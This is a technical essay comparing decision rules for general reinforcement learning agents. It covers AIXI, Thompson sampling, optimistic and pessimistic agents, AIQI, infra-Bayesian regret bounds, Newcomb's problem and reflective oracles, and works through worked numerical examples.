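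Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a version of this prior in which every environment has a twin that punishes departures from $\pi$ and has much more weight. An agent that draws from this prior will usually draw one of the twins and follow $\pi$. Occasionally it will draw an environment without the punishment, depart from $\pi$, and find out whether it is punished. AIXI with the same prior and updating rule never finds out, so the difference is entirely due to the decision rule.

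Under the agent's own prior, however, Thompson sampling can lose far more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues consider a machine with one lever that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and $n$ other levers, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The best policy for any environment the agent draws is to pull the lever that gives 1 in that environment, so the agent tries about half of the $n$ levers, on average, before it finds the right one. If $n$ is 1,000 and the first lever gives 0.999, the agent loses about 500 in the first 1,000 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. A Bayes-optimal agent with a suitable discount pulls the first lever every time and loses 1.

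Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal either, because it never quite stops making tests that lower its reward. The agent Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), achieves strong asymptotic optimality by exploring at random, with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. This had looked impossible in 2015, since Lattimore and Hutter had ruled it out for every deterministic policy. The proof for Inq requires the agent's horizon to be bounded, and it is not known whether any agent that looks further and further ahead could do the same.

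### Optimists and pessimists

An optimistic agent replaces the average over environments with a maximum. It chooses the policy and the remaining hypothesis that together give the most reward, and follows that policy until something contradicts the hypothesis. Then it discards the hypothesis and chooses again. Sunehag and Hutter develop the idea in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

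It is easy to see why optimism works when there are finitely many hypotheses and none involves chance. The agent never discards the true hypothesis, so the most optimistic one it has left predicts at least as much reward as the best policy can actually get. If that prediction holds for long enough, the agent does as well as the best policy; otherwise it discards the hypothesis. With rewards discounted by 10 per cent a step, the agent can fall more than 0.01 short of the best policy only if a contradiction will appear within 44 steps. An agent with ten hypotheses can discard at most nine, so it can fall short by that much on at most 9 × 44 = 396 steps.

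With AIXI's full list of hypotheses, this rule ranks all actions equally, because for each action some hypothesis that fits the history predicts that taking it will bring the maximum reward forever. Sunehag and Hutter's agents therefore use a limited set of hypotheses, which may grow over time. Accordingly, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe optimism as weakly asymptotically optimal only in a restricted set of environments.

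Optimism also violates the axioms for reinforcement learning that Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2011. Suppose one contract gains 0.4 in environment A and loses 0.6 in environment B, and another loses 0.6 in A and gains 0.4 in B. An optimist accepts each contract because each might make a gain. Together they lose 0.2 in either environment, and the 2011 axioms forbid accepting such a pair. Because optimism makes an agent explore systematically, the 2015 paper weakens the axioms so that an optimist can count as rational. However, Sunehag and Hutter warn that their error bounds do not directly guarantee good performance.

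*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes a pessimistic agent that adds hypotheses to a set in order of current weight, highest first, until their total weight passes a threshold $\beta$. The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over this set is highest. This is maximin expected utility, with a set of environments that changes as the agent learns.

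A pessimistic agent would hardly ever explore on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. They also prove, under an assumption about the hypotheses, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. The designer does not have to list these events in advance.

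The agents behave as follows in the choice between the safe action and the risky one:

| Agent | Treatment of environments | One choice, A has weight 0.7 | Choice at every step, A has weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Average | Risky | Always safe |
| Thompson sampling | Random draw | Risky with probability 0.7 | Safe until it first draws A |
| Optimist | Best case | Risky | Risky at the first step |
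| Pessimist, $\beta$ = 0.8 | Worst case among the likeliest | Safe | Safe unless the mentor shows that the risk pays |

In the single choice, the pessimist's decision depends on its threshold. With $\beta$ = 0.6, environment A would pass the threshold by itself, and the pessimist would take the risk.

In the repeated choice, the optimist's first action is only slightly worse by AIXI's standards. Under a prior that gives A a weight of 0.1, trying the risky action is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.586, compared with 0.6 for the safe one. The optimist gives up 0.014 of average value to be sure of ending up with the right action in both environments.

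### An agent that predicts its own returns

All the agents so far have hypotheses about how the world works. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces an agent called AIQI whose hypotheses are instead about its own *return*, the discounted reward it will collect over the next stretch of steps. For every history and action, each hypothesis gives a probability to each possible return, with returns rounded down to a multiple of some small fraction. AIQI gives each hypothesis a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, much as AIXI does with environments. It chooses actions without simulating the world or planning ahead. At each step it takes the action with the highest mean predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

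The main technical difficulty is that the agent does not know the return from an action until the whole stretch is over. AIQI therefore records returns in its history only at regular intervals, which are long enough for each return to be complete before the agent has to predict the next. It has a separate predictor for each position in the interval.

Kim and Lee prove that, if its settings are fine enough, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, with probability 1. For a distance of 0.1 and rewards discounted by 10 per cent a step, AIQI can meet their conditions by acting at random once in 1,000 steps, rounding returns down to the nearest thousandth, looking 66 steps ahead, and recording a return every 104 steps.

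The proof needs a "grain of truth", an assumption that the true distribution of AIQI's returns is among its hypotheses. This is demanding because the returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its hypotheses, so one hypothesis must correctly describe the effects of the whole set. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. AIXI needs no such assumption about itself, because its hypotheses are only about the environment.

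AIQI also cannot learn as well as AIXI from another agent's experience. Suppose that a door leads to a room with a button that dispenses a reward, and that an earlier agent often opened the door but never pressed the button. From that agent's history, AIQI learns that opening the door brings no reward. AIXI can learn how the door works and combine this with what it knows about buttons. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can learn to act optimally from a given agent's history, AIXI can, and Kim and Lee prove that this is not true of AIQI.

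### What these agents still maximise

Like AIXI, AIQI aims for a high expected discounted reward. Apart from its random moves, it chooses the action for which it estimates that expected reward to be highest. We can therefore learn little from it about whether an ideal agent should maximise expected utility. But it does show that an agent could perform about as well as the best policy in the long run without AIXI's model of the world, which weakens the case that every superintelligence must resemble AIXI in structure.

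Thompson sampling, optimism and pessimism depart further from AIXI. They replace its average over environments but keep its average over chance within each environment. An optimist evaluates a policy by its mean reward in the most favourable environment, and a pessimist uses the mean reward in the worst one. All three therefore agree with AIXI once the environment is known.

Asymptotic optimality is itself defined by expected reward, which limits what the theorems can tell us about expected utility. Take an agent with Buchak's risk function $r(p) = p^2$ that knows its environment perfectly. At every step, it can choose a sure reward of 0.6 or a 70 per cent chance of a reward of 1, and it judges each choice separately. It will always take the sure 0.6, while the best policy averages 0.7, so by definition it is not asymptotically optimal. Someone who thinks its attitude to risk is reasonable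 will not accept asymptotic optimality as a test. The theorems do show that an agent need not average over environments to do well in the long run, and that averaging over them may prevent it from doing well.

### Curiosity and traps

A defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that long-run performance is the wrong test. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent caught in a trap where every reward is 0 therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a high reward.

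Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of the complaint. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, and the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event that one can define either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Losing that ability would severely handicap a capable agent in the real world, just as people could not do very much if they could never get hold of anything dangerous.

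The proof depends on environments that reward persistence. Suppose the agent has pulled a lever 20 times with bad results. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the twenty-first pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations don't rule out that environment, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it, so the agent must pull the lever again. The same argument applies after any number of pulls. The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is about 0.7 per cent.

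A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a fixed share of all steps. AIQI, a later agent, is no safer. With two actions and the settings above, it picks each action at least once every 2,000 steps on average, even one it expects to be fatal.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he thought it very unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

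AIXI can decide that it has seen enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a probability of one half to the date never coming. With a discount factor that falls by 10 per cent a step, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. One more try is then worth at most

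$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops. It may be missing a reward of 1 for the rest of its life, but most people would stop too.

This reply defends AIXI's willingness to stop exploring, but not its choice of when to stop. AIXI avoids a trap only if its prior gives the danger enough weight. With one prior it jumps off the roof on the first day, and with a dogmatic one it refuses to touch a harmless lever. Asymptotic optimality removes this dependence on the prior by requiring the agent to try everything, which is worse if any action is deadly.

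### Choosing between the standards

Asymptotic optimality is a reasonable goal if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to step $t$, and then switches to the best policy, loses almost no future value when $t$ is large. They prove that in such an environment, with a well-behaved discount, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning that its average undiscounted loss per step shrinks to zero. Recoverability is hard to satisfy if the discount factor falls by the same percentage at every step, because the agent then never looks further ahead as time passes, and the environment has to let it recover faster and faster.

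Some mistakes in the real world are fatal, which counts against asymptotic optimality as an ideal for agents that act in it. But an agent must settle on a rule before it knows which mistakes are fatal. If it weighs the danger of exploring against the possible gain, it needs a prior, which brings back Bayes-optimality and the question of which prior to use. An independently justified prior would largely settle the matter, because we could then identify the dogmatic prior as a mistake. Markus Müller tried to justify one by finding a natural reference machine, based on how easily different machines simulate one another. This failed because the distribution over machines that he was looking for does not exist.

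A guarantee about the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, would also help. Leike and colleagues think this is probably impossible without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the agent has a trustworthy mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that if Mentee's horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among its hypotheses, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. In a small simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

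When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its full posterior, as AIXI does. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist also comes to match its mentor, but it maximises worst-case reward. Matching a mentor therefore does not favour either decision rule. The pessimist's advantage is that it also has a guarantee against causing unprecedented events. The value of that guarantee depends on how bad such events could be and how much reward the agent gives up to avoid them.

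## Whether any concrete problem calls for an alternative

The guarantees for learning agents described so far assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that it responds to the agent's actions, not to the agent's policy. Either assumption can fail in a world with other people and machines, which may be more complicated than the agent and may predict what it will do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks critics of expected utility for a concrete problem that nobody can solve without an alternative. Problems in which either assumption fails are good candidates, since the guarantees do not cover them.

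### A city's traffic lights

The simplest learning problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. On each round the agent pulls one of several arms and gets a reward. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than it would by always pulling the best arm. If each arm has fixed odds, good algorithms keep the regret after $N$ rounds to roughly $\sqrt{N}$, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Other algorithms work even if the rewards change arbitrarily from round to round. But if there are infinitely many arms, they work only when the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly.

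*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a problem that fits neither theory. An algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Changing one light by a second might make everybody switch destination, so no regular function connects the settings with the waiting times.

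A driver who reaches a light that is red for $r$ seconds and green for $g$ finds it red with probability $r/(r+g)$, and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average. Suppose the light on the beach road is red for 20 seconds in every 60, and the light on the cinema road for 40. Drivers to the beach wait 3.3 seconds on average and drivers to the cinema 13.3, so the worst case is an average wait of 13.3 seconds, when everyone goes to the cinema. If both lights are red for 30 seconds, the average wait is 7.5 seconds wherever people go. An agent can calculate these worst cases without predicting how many drivers will take each road.

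Each of Kosoy's hypotheses assigns a credal set to every setting of the lights. The set contains all distributions with a certain average total number of trips, and it doesn't specify how those trips are split. The agent has to learn the total. Its regret is the difference between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets from the start, and Kosoy proves that an algorithm can keep this regret to roughly $\sqrt{N}$. The method needs informative feedback, such as traffic counts. The regret bounds are often poor in simple problems where each hypothesis only limits an arm's average reward.

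### Regret against a set of distributions

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this approach to a general theory of repeated decisions. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The hypothesis is true if, on every round, the actual distribution is in the set for the action taken. The environment may use a different member of the set each time, and may react to the agent's earlier actions. A domestic robot, for instance, could have precise hypotheses about how objects move when pushed and loose ones about what people do.

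Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of action $a$ over the set $M(a)$. The regret of a policy $\pi$ against $M$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}^{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the environments in which $M$ is true. The first term is the most that the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known $M$ and nothing else. The second is what it can expect to collect.

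This standard is more demanding than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with a probability that is always 0.8. A loose hypothesis puts this probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The best guarantee under that hypothesis is 0.6, so an agent that always plays safe has no regret. But a sharper hypothesis, that the probability is at least 0.75, is also true. If the agent has this hypothesis too, playing safe for 10,000 rounds gives it a regret of 1,500. An agent with low regret against all its hypotheses therefore earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee provided by any of them that is true.

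Learning theorists more often compare an agent with the best single action in hindsight. That standard is higher, but sometimes no agent can meet it. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which an adversary partly controls how the agent's situation changes, and regret by the usual standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### The quantity that governs regret

An action can be useful because it brings reward or because it helps the agent tell its hypotheses apart. The agent is in trouble if it is missing a lot of reward under some hypothesis, yet the actions it takes would produce nearly the same observations whether or not that hypothesis were true. Appel and Kosoy measure this danger with the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, which they adapt from a measure for ordinary hypotheses. For a set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}$ and the agent's current estimate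 $\bar M$ of how the world responds to actions, it is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max f^M-f^{\bar M}(a)\bigr]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}$$

The formula describes a game. The agent picks probabilities $p$ for its actions, and an opponent then gives the hypotheses weights $\mu$ that total at most 1. The opponent's score is the best guarantee under $M$ minus the reward the agent expects from its own estimate. $D$ is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in $M(a)$, so it is zero if the estimate fits the hypothesis. The opponent must keep the average squared distance within $\varepsilon^2$. The measure is "fuzzy" because a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still count, at half the weight. The coefficient of $\mathcal{H}$ as a whole is the game's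 highest value over all estimates.

On each round, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses the action probabilities that are best in a version of this game. They prove that its regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

Here $\beta$ limits the total error of the estimates, $\alpha$ limits how far they overrate rewards, and $\delta$ is a small probability that such a limit fails. Overrating needs its own term because an estimate that is too high may still fit a loose hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the true average is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high.

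The algorithm simulates a betting market to get good estimates. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds are far from it. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the odds overrate rewards. The total wealth in the market never changes, so no bettor can keep winning, and the errors stay small. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and $\delta$ = 0.001, $\beta$ is about 14.5 and $\alpha$ is about 5,400. If the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round.

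Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, which holds for every algorithm. Leaving aside the cost of estimation, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret of their algorithm grows at most like | Regret of any algorithm grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no result |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

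The bounds are far apart, but they still show which problems an agent can learn and which it cannot. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its regret below $T$ raised to a fixed exponent less than 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, the paper's algorithm can, provided that the estimation errors also grow slowly enough.

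For problems with finitely many states and an adversary who partly controls the transitions, the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, while the new bound grows like $T^{1/2}$. Over a million episodes, these come to 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm that achieves the new bound is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match it.

### Whether credal sets require a new rule

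These theorems show that an agent can learn useful facts about a world it cannot fully describe, with a limit on how much expected reward it loses while learning. They do not show that an expected utility maximiser would fail at the same task. Regret against a set is still a difference between expected rewards, so the minimax theorem applies again. Under mild conditions, there is a prior over environments for which the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also Bayes-optimal.

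That prior may be useless in practice. It would depend on the reward function and the number of rounds, and it might have to include elaborate environments that react to everything the agent has done. A credal set is a much shorter way to describe the same ignorance. The argument for credal sets is therefore mainly about what an agent with limited computing power can do, and an inefficient algorithm is not yet enough to settle it.

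The theory also assumes that on every round the agent can still obtain what a true hypothesis guarantees, whatever it did before. This excludes traps, so the results do not cover an agent like AIXI, which cannot start over.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of an agent that faces a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor who is usually right has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this.

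Aryal and colleagues use a version with smaller sums:

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time, agents that take one box usually end up richer than agents that take both, even though taking both pays 1 more whichever prediction was made.

*Causal* decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about. The agent's choice cannot change the contents of the box, so the probability $q$ that the box is full is the same for both actions. Taking one box has expected utility $10q$ and taking both has expected utility $10q+1$, so the agent takes both, whatever $q$ is.

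*Evidential* decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the action. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor expected it, so taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.

An agent can also evaluate a whole policy, including the policy's effect on the prediction. Suppose the policy is to take one box with probability $p$, and a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy. The probability of a full box is then $q=(2\alpha-1)p+1-\alpha$, and the policy is worth

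$$10q+(1-p)$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.9, this is 9 for always taking one box and 2 for always taking both. Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, or above 50.05 per cent with the original sums.

### Actions and outcomes

All three calculations multiply the same utilities by probabilities and add up the results. They differ only in how the probability of a full box depends on the agent's choice. Expected utility maximisers therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem, but it gives none of them a reason to adopt the maximin rule or Buchak's.

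Savage's axioms do not settle whether to take one box or both, because applying them requires first specifying the states of the world. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes is better in each. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking one box yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, taking both yields 1 and 11, and the expected values are 9 for one box and 2 for both. If an agent goes wrong here, the fault is in how it connects actions with outcomes.

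A related problem, Death in Damascus, is consistent with independence, though it can look like a counterexample. Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will visit. If his predictions match the agent's policy exactly, an agent that goes to Damascus with probability $p$ escapes with probability $2p(1-p)$. It always dies if it chooses one city for certain, and it survives half the time if it tosses a coin. The agent therefore seems to prefer the toss to either of its two results, which an expected utility maximiser should never do. But going to Damascus for certain and going there because a coin landed heads carry different risks, because Death responds to the policy. Described by its outcomes, the choice is between a half chance of survival and none, and preferring the half chance satisfies independence.

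Some learning algorithms fail in these problems. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and colleagues that agents which learn a value for each action can settle only on policies that still look best after the environment has responded to them. Such agents may never find the best policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent that has settled on Damascus will find the other city safer, and when it switches, Death switches too. Evaluating whole policies avoids this failure, and an agent can evaluate them by their expected utility.

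### How an infra-Bayesian agent takes one box

In 2023 Kosoy reported in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can represent problems like Newcomb's with environments that respond only to actions. She did not see how to get this result from any other approach to nonrealizability. The method, which infra-Bayesians call the Nirvana trick, uses a set of environments, one for each policy that the predictor might have read. Each environment gives the agent an enormous reward, say 1,000, if the agent does something that the environment's policy rules out.

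| Agent's policy | Environment for one-boxers | Environment for two-boxers | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 9 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |

The agent maximises its worst case, so it takes one box. It never receives the 1,000, which is there only to make the environment that matches the agent's actual policy the worst one. An agent that averaged over the same two environments could wrongly take both boxes in pursuit of this impossible reward. If it gave the environment for one-boxers a weight of 0.6, it would value taking both boxes at about 601 and taking one at about 405.

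Newcomb's problem can be solved without the trick, which depends on the worst-case rule. Aryal and colleagues programmed an agent that does this. They wrote the payoffs and the predictor's formula into the agent's model of the world, and the agent calculates the value of many candidate policies. Because its model includes the whole set-up, there is no credal uncertainty for the worst-case rule to act on, and the agent calculates the ordinary expected value given above. In simulations it consistently chose the best policy given the predictor's accuracy.

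Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they did not simulate a causal or an evidential agent. They accept that an evidential agent would also take one box, but object that it would do so for the wrong reason and could choose badly in similar problems. The usual example is a gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene even if it did no harm, and an evidential agent might give it up without lowering its risk of cancer. This objection to evidential reasoning is fair, but their own agent has the right reason only because its designers supplied it.

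### An infra-Bayesian agent in a bandit

The rest of the paper, accepted by a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference, is about bandits. Aryal and colleagues first confirmed in four environments that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior when there is no Knightian uncertainty.

The next test used two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because its lowest possible chance is higher. At worst, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, the agent gets 0.3 less expected reward a round than it would from arm 1. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5 a round. But each classical agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of chances. As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over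 the permitted range would also pull arm 2.

The most informative test is the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world is risky. It is compared with Bayesian agents that have a prior over both. Some of these take the action with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for the true world.

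| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
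| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. It does much worse than the Bayesian agents in mostly safe worlds.

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Such a pull loses 10 on average but gains 0.4 over the other arm, a net loss of 9.6. In a safe world, a pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

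By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian agent that has worked out which arm pays more often will avoid the disaster if it gives a risky world a probability above 4 per cent, because 10 times that probability is then more than 0.4. The Bayesian agents failed because they started at 1 per cent when the true probability was 99 per cent.

The experiment also doesn't test learning outside the hypothesis class, because the risky world was on the Bayesian agents' list and they gave it too little weight. It shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent from a bad prior, but the agent gives up a lot of reward if the danger is rare. Someone who judges agents by their average reward will prefer the Bayesian in mostly safe worlds, whereas Aryal and colleagues' main claim is about the worst case, which their agent is built to optimise. Although the problems have no changing state and few hypotheses, their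 agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper does show, as a proof of concept, that a program can carry out infra-Bayesian updates and act on them.

### Reflective oracles

Theorists who want to keep expected utility can enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes other agents of the same kind. The obstacle is the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. The problem is to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about which of those strategies the other players are using.

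Small sets of this kind are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some date or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best reply to such an opponent is to defect just before you expect the opponent to, which is also a strategy in the set. The set of all computable strategies does not qualify, because the best reply to a mixture of them may not be computable.

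*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that Kim and Lee also use. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, has more than a given probability of producing a given output. Suppose a program queries whether it is more than 50 per cent likely to print A, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then has exactly a 50 per cent chance of printing A, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold in the query.

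The oracle also removes the ambiguity in AIXI's expected utility, which came from probability that programs leave unassigned. It divides that probability among the possible percepts, so every policy has an ordinary expected utility, although the division may be arbitrary.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the set. If Bayesian players with such priors repeat a known game forever, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also proves that if the players do not know the game but use Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's policy is within any chosen distance of a best reply tends to 1. This second result only partly supports expected utility, because Thompson samplers do not average over environments. The strategies are limit-computable, so a program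 can approach them ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come.

All of this requires the players to share one oracle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that there are many reflective oracles, so somebody would have to coordinate the design of all the agents in advance. This is a serious restriction for agents that meet as strangers. The oracle also doesn't help a limited agent whose world is too large for it to model, which is the case Appel and Kosoy's theory is meant to address.

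### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues built a version of AIXI that addresses problems involving predictors while still maximising expected utility. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $s+4(1-s)$, so it cooperates if $s$ is above two thirds. A causal reasoner would defect at any $s$, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does.

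The agent does not need to be told that others resemble it, because a simplicity prior gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents. Similar agents make the universe's description shorter because they can share much of the same code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others.

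They too use reflective oracles to include all computable universes and the agents themselves in one set of hypotheses, so Kosoy's objection about coordination applies here. Their agents also reason evidentially, which a causal decision theorist will reject. But they handle predictors by changing how the agent connects actions with outcomes, and the agent still maximises expected reward.

### Guarantees without the truth

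An agent might also do well even if none of its hypotheses is true, as long as one is close enough. In what learning theorists call the agnostic approach, the regret may include a term proportional to the number of rounds and to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If that term adds 0.01 a round, the agent may keep losing that much every round forever, which is often acceptable.

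The approach assumes that some hypothesis is a good approximation everywhere. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations tend to hold only in particular regions. Kosoy adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that, as far as she can tell, being Bayes-optimal does not guarantee a bound of this kind, so an agent would need more than expected utility and a prior to get it.

AIXI's own prior has a different kind of partial guarantee. A theorem shows that a predictor using this prior learns to predict a computable pattern in some bits of a sequence, even if no program can compute the rest. The theorem assumes unlimited computing power and a deterministic pattern, and it covers only prediction. Kosoy lists a similar guarantee for agents that take actions among the directions for further research.

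### What would decide between the approaches

Neither learning outside the hypothesis class nor acting under prediction has yet passed Kosoy's test. For credal sets to pass it, someone would have to find a learning problem in which a computationally efficient agent with credal hypotheses has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, while every equally efficient Bayesian agent keeps losing a fixed amount per round. Without the limit on computing power, the minimax theorem implies that some Bayesian agent does equally well. Both sides would also have to accept the standard against which regret is measured, and the best guarantee that follows from any true hypothesis seems a reasonable one.

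If someone proved that a simplicity prior lets an agent exploit every simple regularity in an otherwise incomputable world, that would favour expected utility. An ideal agent such as AIXI would then get the main benefit of credal sets from its ordinary prior, though a real agent might still need the sets themselves. It would also help to know whether agents that model one another still learn to predict each other when they consult different reflective oracles. If they do, Kosoy's objection would be much weaker.

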